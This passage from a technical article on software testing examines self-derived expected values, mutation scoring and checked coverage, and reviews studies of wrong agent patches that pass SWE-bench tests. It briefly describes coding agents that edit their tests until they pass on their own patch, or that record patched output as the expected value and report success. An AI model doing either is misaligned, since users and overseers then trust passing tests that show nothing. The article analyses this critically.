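Testing a single well-chosen value works better here. The sine of π/6 is 0.5, and the three functions return about 0.556, 1 and 0.125, so an ordinary check with a small tolerance catches all of them. Relational checks are more useful for problems like finding the shortest route, where the tester has no known answer to compare against.

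*How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2014) measured how close a set of relations can come to a complete oracle. After three hours of training, students wrote 99 valid relations for five Java programs. The researchers made 4,733 mutants of the programs and compared the relations with a check that detected only crashes and one that compared every output with that of the correct program.

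Of the 99 relations, 19 each closed at least 90% of the gap between the crash check and the full comparison on its own, while 14 each closed less than 10%. When relations were chosen at random, closing 90% of the gap took three to six of them on average, depending on the program. Choosing relations that tested different aspects of the program generally worked better. This fits the sine example, where each new check helped only if it excluded something the others allowed.

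The relations also exposed three real faults in the original programs. However, these programs were small and had clear specifications, and each experiment used up to a thousand test inputs. A benchmark test that applies one relation to one input should therefore catch much less.

The students also proposed 11 invalid relations, and a test based on an invalid relation could reject a correct program. The trainers removed them before the experiment, usually after reading for less than a minute, but Liu and colleagues note that the trainers knew the specifications very well.

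## What happens when the expected value comes from the code being tested?

The faulty `median` function returns 3 for `[3, 1, 10, 2]`, although the right answer is 2.5. This exact-value check passes anyway:

```python
assert median([3, 1, 10, 2]) == 3
```

The assertion checks the returned number as strictly as possible, but its expected value is wrong in the same way as the code. If the 3 came from running the function, a passing test shows only that the function still returns the same value as before.

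### Copied, computed and misread values

An agent could have written that assertion by running the function and pasting in the output. It could also have written it without running anything, if it believed that the median of an even-length list is the upper of the two middle values. Another way to go wrong is to compute the expected value by calling the function again:

```python
xs = [3, 1, 10, 2]
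expected = median(sorted(xs))
assert median(xs) == expected
```

Copied and computed values are *self-derived expectations* because they come from the code being tested. A misread value isn't self-derived, but it agrees with the faulty code because both follow the same wrong rule. Human testers make this mistake too, as in Baral and Offutt's quiz-scheduler test, which expected 14 March.

In the earlier notation, the set of accepted observations *A*(*x*) should depend only on the specification. If a test computes its expected value from the patch *P*, *A*(*x*) changes with *P*. In the extreme case, *A*(*x*) = {*o*(*P*(*x*))}, and the test accepts whatever the patch does. An expected value pasted from a run of the code instead fixes *A*(*x*) at that version's output, so the test accepts that version's mistakes but can detect later changes.

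| Expected value | Can a reader tell from the test's source? | What the test can still catch |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from the output | Rarely, because it looks like any other constant | Later changes to the output |
| Computed by calling the code | Usually, by tracing where the value comes from | Faults that affect the two sides differently |
| Based on a misreading | No, the reader has to compare it with the issue | Code that breaks the misread rule |

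A copied value and a misread value can produce identical tests, as the `== 3` example shows. A constant with 16 decimal places suggests that someone pasted it, but it may still be correct. To tell whether a constant is correct, a reader has to work out the answer from some other source.

A test that calls the code on both sides of a comparison can still detect faults. The negation check on the median does this, and it caught the original bug because few faults change both results and leave one the negative of the other.

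### A holding pattern 24% too small

Canedo measured how much tests' ability to detect faults suffers when they compute expected values from the code being tested, using the air traffic control simulator described earlier. The simulator had 12 suites of property tests, which ran 9,870 generated scenarios in under two seconds. Canedo made 366 mutants of four modules, ran the property tests and the hand-written tests separately, and compared which mutants each set of tests killed.

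| Module | Mutants | Killed by both | Property tests only | Hand-written tests only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding patterns | 44 | 12 | 0 | 21 | 11 |
| Approach eligibility | 19 | 17 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Angles | 50 | 40 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Collision avoidance | 253 | 51 | 2 | 35 | 165 |
| Total | 366 | 120 | 3 | 64 | 179 |

The property tests killed only three mutants that the hand-written tests missed, while the hand-written tests killed 64 that the property tests missed. The holding-pattern tests killed no additional mutants, which Canedo traced partly to one expected value.

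An aircraft in a holding pattern flies laps of a racetrack-shaped course, whose width should be twice the aircraft's turn radius. The test allowed the width to differ from that by 6%. In outline, it did this:

```python
expected = 2 * turn_radius(aircraft.speed)
assert 0.94 * expected <= width <= 1.06 * expected
```

`turn_radius` belongs to the module under test, and `aircraft.speed` is the speed at which the simulator flew the aircraft. One mutant lowered the holding speed from 230 knots to 200. The turn radius grows with the square of the speed, so the pattern was 24% too narrow, at (200/230)² ≈ 0.76 of its proper width. The test calculated its expected width from the same wrong speed, so the expected width shrank by the same proportion and the check passed.

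If a fault multiplies both the measured value *m* and the expected value *e* by *k*, then *km*/*ke* = *m*/*e*, so a check on the ratio gives the same result as it would without the fault. Generating more flights wouldn't expose the fault, because *k* cancels for every flight.

### Changing only the source of the expected value

Canedo repaired the test by calculating the expected width from published aviation procedures, including the holding speed for the aircraft's altitude, and kept the same assertions and 6% tolerance. The repair raised the number of mutants the test suite killed from 12 to 21, out of 46 in the module (44 without duplicates). Replacing the call to `turn_radius` accounted for one of the nine additional kills, and replacing the aircraft's actual speed with the published speed accounted for the other eight.

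Those eight mutants are less significant than they sound because they affected only three lines of code, the same three tests killed all of them, and the hand-written tests already caught seven. Taking expected values from the code being tested also explains only part of the suite's weakness, because 15 of the mutants the suite originally missed were in functions it never called.

Canedo then made the reverse change to a sound test. The simulator keeps an aircraft eligible for an approach through brief interruptions, but withdraws eligibility after four seconds. The test had added up the length of each interruption from its own inputs. Canedo made it read the simulator's timer instead, a change that a reviewer could easily see as a simplification. The suite had killed 18 of 19 mutants before the change and killed 14 after it. One of the four it no longer killed had a fault in the timer's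 running total, which the test now read.

A test using a separate model of the eligibility rule, maintained outside the code under test, killed the same 18 mutants as the original test. The original test could catch them without a second implementation because its expected values came from a source the mutants couldn't change.

Only some self-derived values weaken a test. Canedo found six such values in three of the 12 suites, and two of the six accounted for 11 of the 12 mutants that repairs recovered. Of the other four, one only helped to position the aircraft at the start of a scenario, and another set a limit so loose that a more accurate value made no difference. A self-derived value weakens a test when it determines the expected result and the fault changes it along with the measurement.

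Whether such a test misses a fault also depends on which code contains the fault. One test compared a terrain warning with the simulator's reported vertical speed for the aircraft. Repairing the test caught no additional mutants in the warning code, but it caught three more once Canedo also mutated the code that calculates vertical speed.

Banning computed expected values would have made things worse. Canedo cites a published guideline that an expected value should be a constant, not computed by the test. That rule would reject the repaired holding-pattern test, which calculates its value from published figures, and accept a 3 pasted from the output of `median`. Measures of how much code an assertion depends on also miss the defect, because the faulty code influences both sides of the comparison.

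The simulator's logs had a similar problem. When two aircraft are about to collide, one should climb and the other descend. A late step in the code could override this and send both a climb command if both were on final approach. The logs recorded the directions chosen before that step, so all 147 recorded events looked correct. Canedo found the bug by writing a test that checked the commands the aircraft received.

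All these results come from one simulator, whose author also wrote the tests and the study. For the holding-pattern module, the author used the same language model to write the code and the tests. The counts don't generalise, because another project could have far more or far fewer expected values taken from the code being tested. The cancellation is arithmetic, so it would happen in any project with a check of this kind.

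### Do language models assert what the code does or what it should do?

Older test generators such as EvoSuite run a program and assert whatever it returns. Language models can also read names, comments and documentation, so they might work out what the program is meant to do. In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) tested this on 24 Java projects. They showed models a method, a test and an assertion, and asked whether the assertion was correct. In some trials, they first put a fault into the method.

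A fault doesn't change what the code should do, so a model that judged assertions by the intended behaviour would give the same answer whether or not the code was faulty. The table shows how often each model recognised a correct assertion when given the whole class. The last row comes from a later revision of the paper.

| Model | With correct code | With faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 44% | 37% |
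| DeepSeek V3 | 55% | 39% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 47% |
| Codestral | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92% | 65% |

Every model did worse with faulty code, and the strongest had the largest drop. Warning GPT-4o-mini that the code might contain bugs didn't change the pattern. In a separate set of developer-written tests, replacing test names such as `shouldThrowForExistingPath` with names like `test0`, and variable names with names like `var0`, lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by up to 15 percentage points. Scores with correct code were low partly because the models sometimes rejected a correct assertion as too vague.

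Judging an assertion is different from writing one. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 write tests for 145 pull requests from three Python projects: SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They first put faults into the new code, keeping only faults that the project's own tests missed and that some other test could detect. The model saw the old code, the faulty new code and the differences between them. It could revise each test for up to six turns until the test passed and covered the changed lines. Charoosaei and colleagues then ran each test on both the faulty code and the correct code:

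| Result of the generated test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes only on the faulty code | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Passes only on the correct code | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Tests that required the fault were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as tests that caught it. In one SciPy example, the fault reversed a check for a missing optimiser, so calling the function with its default settings raised an error, and the generated test asserted that it should. Between 37% and 57% of the tests that required a fault expected an exception, compared with 3% to 9% of those that caught one. When tests that expected an exception were excluded, tests that required a fault were still at least 2.6 times as common as tests that caught one.

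Much of this happens because test generators usually keep a test only if it passes on the current code. If that code has a fault, a test that catches it fails, and the generator repairs or discards the test. The few tests in the second row exist only because Charoosaei and colleagues kept tests that were still failing when the model ran out of turns.

The rates may not carry over to an agent fixing a bug, because Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, the faults were artificial, and the model had no issue text describing what the code should do. But the rule about passing tests would have the same effect on any model. An agent that edits its tests until they pass on its own patch is applying that rule.

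### Recording current behaviour on purpose

There are good reasons to copy expected values from the output of existing code. A *regression test* detects unintended changes, so the current behaviour can be the right expectation even if nobody ever wrote it down. If users rely on the order of a report's columns, a test that records that order protects them. The specification for a refactor is mostly to keep the old behaviour.

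This defence applies to output from the code *before* the patch, on inputs where the patch should change nothing. Output from the patched code can help detect later changes, but it isn't evidence that the patch is correct. If an agent patches `median`, records the new result as the expected value and reports that its test passes, the test has only compared the patched code with its own output.

In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used 73 tasks in which a program had to keep meeting its original requirement after an upgrade to Python, Node.js or SQLite. They got the expected outputs by running the old program on the old version. With typical inputs, the tests still accepted 41% of the wrong repairs. Adding one unusual input, based on the release notes, cut this to 6.5%. A trustworthy expected value was therefore of limited use until the test also had an input that the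 upgrade affected.

It can be hard to tell which old outputs should stay the same. In the same study, a language model wrote up to three extra inputs per task and marked whether each still required the old output. Tests that used all these inputs accepted 7% of the wrong repairs, while tests that used only the inputs marked as still requiring the old output accepted 15.7%. The model had often marked the inputs that best exposed wrong repairs as no longer requiring the old output.

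Tests that compare against recorded output can also be as brittle as snapshot tests. *Industrial Practice of LLM-Based Test Case Carving and Assertion Generation (Experience Paper)* (2026) describes a tool that turns recorded web traffic into tests. The tool uses a model to choose which fields to check, so that the tests don't depend on details such as timestamps.

A recorded mistake can last a long time. Charoosaei and colleagues followed 2,480 of the tests that required a fault through later pull requests. By the end of the history they studied, 83% to 91% of these tests, depending on the project, still passed with the fault and failed without it. Most of the others dropped out because developers had rewritten the faulty code. Fixing such a fault makes the test fail, so the fix looks like the mistake. The developer then has to work out whether the old value was a requirement or just what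 the program happened to return.

### When one agent writes both the patch and the test

Suppose an issue says that `median` gives the wrong answer for even-length lists. An agent decides that the function should return the lower of the two middle values, changes the code accordingly and writes this test:

```python
assert median([3, 1, 10, 2]) == 2
```

The test fails on the old code, which returns 3, and passes on the patch. That is the pattern a benchmark requires of a fail-to-pass test, yet both the patch and the test are wrong. The agent based both on the same misreading of the issue, without copying anything from the program.

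*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) calls this a common-mode failure, where two things fail on the same inputs because they share a cause. It takes the term from work by Knight and Leveson. Errors in the patch and the test are then correlated, so a passing test is weaker evidence than if their errors were independent. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) applies the same reasoning to code review. Without an outside specification, a reviewing model can only compare the code with itself, and a model from the same family may have the same blind spots as the one that wrote the code.

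Writing the test before the patch removes one source of error, because the agent has no patched output to copy. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured the effect with five models on short programming tasks. It took faulty programs that models had written from the task descriptions, and compared tests written later in the same conversation as the faulty code with tests written in a new conversation from the description alone. The tests written after the code caught about 14% of the faults, and those written from the description alone caught about 25%.

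The models seemed to rely more on the faulty code than on the description. When a model had both, its tests detected faults at a rate only about 2 percentage points higher than when it had the code alone. Giving it the description alone raised the rate by another 13 points. Asking the models to reason step by step first didn't eliminate the difference. Tests written from the description didn't consistently cover more code, and in many cases they triggered the faults less frequently than the other tests. They still caught more faults, which suggests that their expected values were more often right.

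Even these tests missed three quarters of the faults. The researchers had chosen faults that were hard to find, so some tests probably lacked an input that would expose the fault. Others may have repeated the misreading behind the faulty program, since models had written both the tests and the programs from the same description. The study's faulty programs also existed before the tests, so it doesn't cover a risk of working test-first. An agent that writes its tests first will write the patch to satisfy them, and a mistaken expectation in a test can end up in the code.

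Having a second model write the test helps only if it doesn't share the first model's misreading of the issue. *Who Verifies the Builder?* points out that the second model could pick up the misreading from the first model's code, explanation or tests. Even if it sees none of these, an ambiguous issue may mislead both models in the same way, and similar training may lead them to the same guess.

There is only weak evidence that having a different model write the tests helps. In their study of upgrades, Chen and colleagues compared tests that a model wrote for its own repairs with tests from other models, on 21 tasks. A model's own tests were no worse at stopping its wrong repairs, and the strongest model's tests worked best. But the models chose only the inputs, while the old program supplied the expected outputs. The study therefore didn't cover the case where independence should matter most,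 in which a model's misreading leads it to write a wrong expected value.

Review by another model has the same weakness when the reviewer can't tell correct code from incorrect code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten models judge pairs of correct and incorrect implementations written by agents using their own and other models. Seven of the reviewers accepted 77% to 95% of the incorrect implementations. The other three were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

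Giving the tester more information about the intended behaviour can reduce both kinds of mistake. According to *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026), a tester who doesn't know what should happen in an unusual case may leave it out and miss a bug, or may guess wrong and reject correct code. The paper recommends writing a short list of rules and turning each into a check. For `median`, one rule could be that the result for `[1, 2]` is 1.5. A test of that rule would fail on the agent's patch, which returns 1, whichever model wrote the test.

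## How is the strength of an assertion measured?

The most common measure of a test suite is *line coverage*, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. It can't measure the strength of an assertion, as these two tests show:

```python
def test_a():
    r = median([3, 1, 10, 2])

def test_b():
    r = median([3, 1, 10, 2])
    assert r == 2.5
```

Both tests run the same lines of `median`, so deleting the assertion leaves the coverage unchanged. *Assessing Oracle Quality with Checked Coverage* (Schuler and Zeller, 2011) describes a real test like the first one, from Jaxen, a Java library for searching XML documents. The test gave a parser a list of valid patterns and ran 83% of its statements, but never checked a result, so it would have passed even if the parser had returned garbage every time.

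### Checked coverage

Schuler and Zeller proposed counting a statement as covered only if it influences a value that an assertion checks. Their tool records a run of the tests and works backwards from each assertion. It marks the statements that computed the checked value, the statements that supplied their inputs, and the conditions that decided whether any of these statements ran. *Checked coverage* is the share of traceable statements that the tool marks.

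This is their example, translated into Python:

```python
def maximum(a, b):
    global calls
    calls += 1
    if a > b:
        result = a
    else:
        result = b
    return result

assert maximum(5, 4) == 5
```

The tool leaves out `result = b`, which didn't run, and `calls += 1`, which ran but didn't affect the checked value. Line coverage would count `calls += 1`.

Across seven Java projects, the tests ran 67% of statements on average, and checked coverage averaged 43%. The measured gap is somewhat too large, because the tool couldn't trace some library code and didn't count a common way of testing for exceptions as a check.

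The Jaxen parser test had a checked coverage of 0%. Adding one assertion that the result was not null raised it to 65%, although the test would still pass if the parser returned any wrong non-null result. In the earlier notation, checked coverage measures how much code affects the observation *o*(*P*(*x*)) and does not depend on how many values *A*(*x*) accepts. For `median`, the assertions `r is not None` and `r == 2.5` get the same score.

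An assertion also scores well on checked coverage when its expected value comes from the code under test. In `assert median(xs) == median(sorted(xs))`, `median` computes both sides of the comparison, so the tool marks all the code in `median` that ran as checked. Canedo points out that every metric surveyed in Hossain and Dwyer's *Oracle-based Test Adequacy Metrics* (2022) has this weakness. Repairing the holding-pattern test left checked coverage unchanged, although the suite then killed more mutants.

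### Mutation scoring

Mutation scoring measures whether tests fail when the code changes. It has four steps:

1. Run the tests on the original program and confirm that they pass.
2. Use a tool to make mutants of the program.
3. Run the tests on each mutant and count the ones they kill.
4. Leave out *equivalent mutants*, which behave exactly like the original on every input, and calculate the score:

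mutation score = mutants killed / (all mutants − equivalent mutants).

Here is a correct version of `median` for non-empty lists:

```python
def median(xs):
    ys = sorted(xs)
    k = len(ys) // 2
    if len(ys) % 2 == 1:
        return ys[k]
    return (ys[k - 1] + ys[k]) / 2
```

The table shows seven mutants and four tests. Every test calls `median([3, 1, 10, 2])`, and only the assertion differs.

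| Change to the code | No assertion | `r is not None` | `min(xs) <= r <= max(xs)` | `r == 2.5` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `sorted(xs)` becomes `xs` | survives | survives | survives | killed |
| `+` becomes `-` | survives | survives | killed | killed |
| `/ 2` becomes `* 2` | survives | survives | survives | killed |
| The last line returns `None` | survives | killed | killed | killed |
| `len(ys) // 2` becomes `len(ys) * 2` | killed | killed | killed | killed |
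| `return ys[k]` becomes `return None` | survives | survives | survives | survives |
| `== 1` becomes `>= 1` | survives | survives | survives | survives |
| Mutation score | 1/6 (17%) | 2/6 (33%) | 3/6 (50%) | 5/6 (83%) |

The last mutant is equivalent because the remainder after dividing by 2 is always 0 or 1, so it doesn't count toward the score. The mutant that changes `return ys[k]` is a real fault, but it affects only lists of odd length, so no assertion about this list could kill it.

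No algorithm can identify every equivalent mutant. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) treats equivalent mutants as rare enough to ignore. Other researchers assume that a mutant is equivalent if a project's full test suite fails to kill it. This assumption would wrongly discard the `return ys[k]` mutant if the suite tested only lists of even length.

The score also treats the original program as correct. Suppose the original is the faulty `median` from earlier sections and the test requires 3, a value copied from its output. A mutant that skips the sorting returns 10, so the test kills it and the score rises, even though the test would reject the right answer. A test whose expected value is copied from the output can therefore score well, while one that computes its expected value by calling the code may score badly, as in the holding-pattern test.

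The mutation score also doesn't fall when an assertion is too strict. Astropy's test of the exact wording of an error message would kill a mutant that reworded the message, and this would count as a success in the score. A high mutation score is evidence that a test detects changes, including changes that a correct patch could make.

### Kills by crash and kills by assertion

One of the `median` mutants was killed without any assertion, because it read past the end of the list and crashed. Crashes like this can make up much of a mutation score. When Schuler and Zeller deleted every assertion from the seven projects' own tests, the tests still killed 54% of the mutants they had killed before. About 80% of those kills came from crashes and other runtime errors. Most of the rest came from checks inside testing libraries, which the researchers hadn't removed.

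To measure an assertion's strength, researchers have to exclude mutants killed by a crash. Schuler and Zeller credited the assertion with a kill only if the test failed with an assertion error. Other researchers remove the assertions, run the tests again, and subtract the mutants that still die.

Subtraction and sorting by error type can give different results. If a mutant changes the last line of `median` to return `None`, the check `min(xs) <= r <= max(xs)` raises a `TypeError`, because Python can't compare a number with `None`. Subtraction credits this kill to the assertion, since the mutant survives without it, but sorting by error type doesn't, since the error isn't an `AssertionError`.

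Hossain, Filieri and colleagues (2023), in *Neural-Based Test Oracle Generation*, used subtraction on a large scale. They were evaluating TOGA, a tool that used a language model to choose assertions for tests whose inputs came from EvoSuite. They built three test suites for 25 Java projects, each with the same 34,378 tests. One suite had no assertions, one had EvoSuite's, and one had TOGA's. They then ran all three on 51,385 mutants:

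| Suite | Mutants killed | Killed by this tool's assertions but not the other's |
|---|---|---|
| No explicit assertion | 20,597 | – |
| EvoSuite's assertions | 9,814 more | 3,026 |
| TOGA's assertions | 6,893 more | 105 |

EvoSuite's tests would have killed about two thirds of the mutants they killed even without assertions. TOGA's developers reported that it found 57 real bugs, but Hossain and colleagues showed that 38 of them caused crashes when the test ran. Detecting those 38 required no assertion, so the reported total made TOGA look better than it was.

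The three suites also allow a nearly controlled comparison of assertion forms, because all three had the same inputs and the two with assertions had the same number of assertions. Equality assertions made up 57% of EvoSuite's assertions and 17% of TOGA's, while not-null checks made up 10% and 50%. One mutant removed the line that set a web request's method. EvoSuite's assertion compared the method with the expected text and failed, but TOGA's checked only that the method was not null, so it passed.

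TOGA's suite had so few equality assertions partly because the researchers had removed every assertion that failed on the original program. This removed 74% of TOGA's equality assertions but only 10% of its not-null checks, because TOGA had to predict expected values and its looser checks were much more likely to be right. EvoSuite avoided this problem by copying its expected values from the program's output.

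A later tool, TOGLL (Hossain and Dwyer, 2024), narrowed the difference. Its evaluation used the same three-suite design with 69,793 mutants and excluded those killed without an assertion. EvoSuite's assertions killed 15,985 of the rest and TOGLL's killed 13,318, including 1,023 that EvoSuite's missed. TOGLL killed one of these, a mutant that returned null instead of an angle, by checking only that the result was not null. EvoSuite's assertion checked a value that the mutated method didn't affect. TOGLL used a model with 110 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the study's results are more dated than its design.

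### The number and type of assertions

Zhang and Mesbah (2015), in *Assertions Are Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, examined whether suites with more assertions kill more mutants, using five Java projects with 24,701 assertions in total. In one experiment, they kept all of a project's test methods but only a random selection of its assertions, varying the number kept. The correlation between the number of assertions and the mutation score was between 0.93 and 0.98 in every project.

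Because the researchers chose the assertions at random, this is good evidence that removing developers' assertions lowers the score. It doesn't show that adding assertions to a test will raise the score. Developers' assertions tend to check different things, so each extra one may catch something new, but fifty copies of `r is not None` kill no more mutants than one.

The scores were also relative to the number of mutants that each project's full suite killed. Zhang and Mesbah assumed that any mutant the full suite missed was equivalent to the original program, so the full suite always scored 100%. For JFreeChart, a library for drawing charts, the full suite killed 11,299 of 34,635 mutants, and they excluded the other two thirds from the calculation. Many of those were probably real faults in code that the tests never ran, since the suite covered only 45% of statements.

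The paper compared types of assertion only on JFreeChart. For each type, it built 50 suites that kept every test method but only 100 assertions of that type. Suites with `assertTrue` and `assertFalse` scored highest, ahead of those with equality assertions and null checks. The paper's text ranks null checks last, but its table of statistical tests implies that equality assertions did worse. Types next to each other in the ranking differed by only about one percentage point.

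The name of an assertion method reveals little about what it checks, so this result doesn't mean that true-or-false checks are stronger than exact-value checks. `assertTrue(a.equals(b))` can compare two whole objects, while `assertEquals(3, rows.size())` checks one number. Zhang and Mesbah also say they couldn't separate the effect of the method from that of the value it checked, since `assertTrue` always receives a Boolean. Their mutation tool stopped at the first assertion that failed, so it didn't count other assertions that would have caught the same mutant.

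Zhang and Mesbah found that checked coverage, the share of statements whose results the assertions check, predicted the mutation score well. Among suites with equal checked coverage, statement coverage correlated only weakly to moderately with the number of mutants that assertions killed.

### Changing only the returned value

An ordinary mutant can survive because the test's input doesn't expose the fault or because the assertion doesn't catch it. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a metric, Oracle Strength, that tries to measure the assertion alone. It changes a function's return value at the return statement. If the test reaches that line, the wrong value usually goes straight to the test, so whether it is detected depends on the assertion.

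The metric changes values by rules that depend on their type. It also changes the type of exception that a function throws. The score is the share of changes reached by the test that its assertions detect. Unexpected crashes don't count as detections.

Shi and colleagues had four models, including GPT-5.4, write tests for 895 complex Java functions with four kinds of prompt. They scored the tests that compiled and passed on the original function:

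| What the function produces | Typical change | Changes detected |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean | True becomes false, or the reverse | 89.9% |
| Value from a fixed list | The next value in the list | 86.8% |
| String | Extra text at the end | 86.2% |
| Object | Null, or an object with default contents | 80.0% |
| Number | One more than before | 78.1% |
| Collection | An empty collection, or one with a single element | 71.0% |
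| Exception | A different type of exception | 62.5% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because some changes are easier to detect than others. Any assertion that requires a Boolean to be true will fail when it becomes false, but `r > 0` still passes when `r` changes from 5 to 6. The low score for collections is more worrying than the one for numbers, because emptying a list is a large change.

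The score for objects varied widely with the kind of change. The tests usually detected a change that replaced an object with null, but they detected only 53 of 163 changes (32.5%) that kept the object's type and replaced the values used to build it with defaults. A check that the object isn't null would catch the first kind of change and miss the second. Many of the undetected exception changes were probably missed for a similar reason, since a test that expects any `Exception` accepts almost every exception type.

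A test can score well here and still be poor, because the metric leaves out code the test never reached. In a separate measurement, Shi and colleagues deleted the contents of `catch` blocks, which handle errors, and the tests detected only 10% of the deletions. Most of the other deletions probably went undetected because the test inputs never caused an error.

Oracle Strength also treats the original function as correct. The researchers showed the models its code and excluded tests that were inconsistent with it, so a test that copied a mistake from the function could get the maximum score.

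### Searching for both kinds of mistake

Mutation scores and Oracle Strength are used to find false acceptances. OASIs, the tool by Jahangirova and colleagues that GAssert builds on, also looks for false rejections. It uses a test generator to search for inputs that expose either kind of mistake in assertions placed inside a program to check its variables as it runs.

To find a false rejection, OASIs gives the program a new branch that runs only if the assertion is false. It then searches for an input that reaches the branch, such as 5.0 in the earlier rounding example.

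To find a missed fault, OASIs inserts a fault into the program and searches for an input where the fault changes a variable used in the assertion but does not change whether the assertion passes. In the same example, 0.33 is such an input.

GAssert uses these examples to improve the assertion. It keeps two populations of candidate assertions and repeatedly combines and alters the best ones. One population favours candidates with few false rejections, the other favours those that miss few faults, and they periodically exchange their best members. OASIs then searches the resulting assertion for new mistakes. The cycle repeats until OASIs finds none or the time limit is up (90 minutes by default).

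Terragni and colleagues tried GAssert on 34 Java methods, starting from assertions that another tool had inferred from the program's behaviour. The improved assertions missed 40% fewer faults on average and caused no false rejections in the final checks. Their mutation score was 34% higher on average. The tests and mutants used to measure this score came from different tools than the ones used to improve the assertions, so GAssert is less likely to have fitted its assertions to one set of mutants. GAssert also matched the average score of assertions that 102 developers had improved by hand.

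These results may not apply to benchmark tests. An assertion inside a program must hold for every input, while one in a test usually covers a single input with a known answer. GAssert also gets its examples of correct behaviour by running the original program, so if that program is wrong, GAssert will look for assertions that accept the mistake. It also can't detect when an assertion rejects a valid alternative to the original. For example, an assertion that required pytest's 42-character limit would never falsely reject the reference patch, however many inputs GAssert tried.

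### How mutants differ from agents' wrong patches

Mutation testing rests on two assumptions, which *Test vs Mutant* (2026) calls the competent programmer hypothesis and the coupling effect. The first is that programmers write nearly correct code, so real faults resemble small changes. The second is that tests that catch simple faults will also catch most complicated ones.

An agent's wrong patch can violate the first assumption. A mutant usually starts from correct code and changes one thing, while an agent starts from faulty code and may misunderstand what is wrong with it. CodeStory's SymPy patch skipped a whole check instead of correcting it. A tool that swaps operators in the reference patch would be unlikely to produce that change.

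Agents also tend to run their code before submitting it, which probably catches patches that crash on the example in the issue. The wrong patches that reach a benchmark should therefore be harder to detect than random mutants, 40% of which were killed without an assertion in Hossain and colleagues' study. Tests that kill most mutants may still miss many of the wrong patches that agents submit.

There is some evidence that the choice of faults affects a test suite's score. In *A study of the influence of assertions and mutants on test suite effectiveness*, Zhang (2016) found that a suite's measured effectiveness depended significantly on how the faults were made and which kind of statement contained them. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs in large language models generated code?* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly evaluated measures such as mutation testing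 and coverage on programs written by developers. In those studies, mutation testing generally predicted which tests find faults better than coverage did, but this may not hold for code written by agents.

One response is to make mutants that are harder for tests to detect. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) uses language models to write mutants that target weaknesses in an existing set of tests, then runs a much larger set to check which mutants are real faults. *Probe to Generate*, described earlier, does something similar with SWE-bench's reference patches. A mutant that passes the original tests and fails the larger set is much closer to an agent's plausible but wrong patch. But researchers can't use these mutants to estimate what share of wrong patches the original tests would accept, because they chose the mutants for passing those tests.

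## How many wrong patches pass benchmark tests, and how often is a weak assertion to blame?

Well before coding agents existed, researchers knew that wrong patches could pass tests. In 2015, Qi and colleagues re-examined patches from program-repair tools of the early 2010s, which tried small edits to a program until its tests passed. According to Wang and colleagues, most of the passing patches amounted to deleting functionality. Some of the test set-ups were also faulty. In the experiments on the programming language PHP, according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, the patched interpreter was used to help decide whether it had passed its own tests.

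Also in 2015, Smith and colleagues graded patches with a second, independently written set of tests. The second set exposed patches that passed the first without properly fixing the program, including some by novice human programmers.

Those repair tools could run the tests used to evaluate their patches, so they could fit a patch to them. SWE-bench hides its tests from the agent. Four studies have since used SWE-bench Verified to measure how many wrong patches pass anyway.

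### Failures that needed no new tests

Wang and colleagues retested 877 passing patches from three agents that had scored between 53% and 62%. The benchmark had run only the test files that each pull request changed, so the researchers ran every test file in the project, ignoring tests of coding style and tests that sometimes failed on the reference patch. Sixty-eight patches (7.8%) failed, which lowered the agents' scores by 3.8 to 5.2 percentage points.

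The benchmark didn't run the existing project tests that caught these 68 patches, so a weak assertion can't be the reason the patches passed.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found a fault in how the benchmark reads test results. Its grading program extracts each test's name and result from a log. Some Django tests print a description on a second line, and the program recorded the description as the name, so one task's list included a test called "Regression for #9362". Mistakes of this kind affected the test lists of 271 of the 500 tasks. After Yu and colleagues corrected the program and the lists, 79 patches that had counted as passing no longer passed.

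### What the 29.6% in PatchDiff measures

Wang and colleagues also looked for errors that no existing test would catch. Their tool, PatchDiff, prompts a language model to write tests that pass with the agent's patch and fail with the reference patch, or vice versa. It runs each test 20 times with each patch and counts those that pass every time with one patch and fail at least once with the other.

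PatchDiff found such a test for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. These patches behave differently from the reference patch on some input, but that alone doesn't make them wrong. Later authors sometimes miss this distinction. Li and colleagues, for example, cite 29.6% as the share of passing patches that are behaviourally incorrect.

To find out how many were wrong, Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and four correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51. One undecided patch came from a task about an error when saving a figure in Matplotlib, a plotting library. The agent's patch removed the link between the figure and its drawing area before saving, and left the link empty on loading. The reference patch kept the drawing area accessible after loading. The issue didn't ask for either behaviour.

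Eleven of the 22 wrong patches made the requested change but broke something else, as CodeStory's SymPy patch did. Six fixed the problem only for some inputs. The remaining five contained harmful extra changes or plain coding errors.

The study's best-known estimate, that about 11% of passing patches are wrong, combines the results of PatchDiff and the full developer tests. If 22 in every 77 of the 260 differing patches are wrong, about 74 are wrong in total. The full developer tests caught another 23 that PatchDiff had missed, which brings the count to about 97 of the 877 passing patches.

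That calculation counts every undecided patch as correct. If all the undecided patches were wrong, the result would be nearly 31%. Most of the uncertainty comes from issues that don't specify what the code should do, so inspecting more patches wouldn't remove it. Some of the 594 patches that neither check flagged could also be wrong.

### Tests aimed at wrong versions of the reference patch

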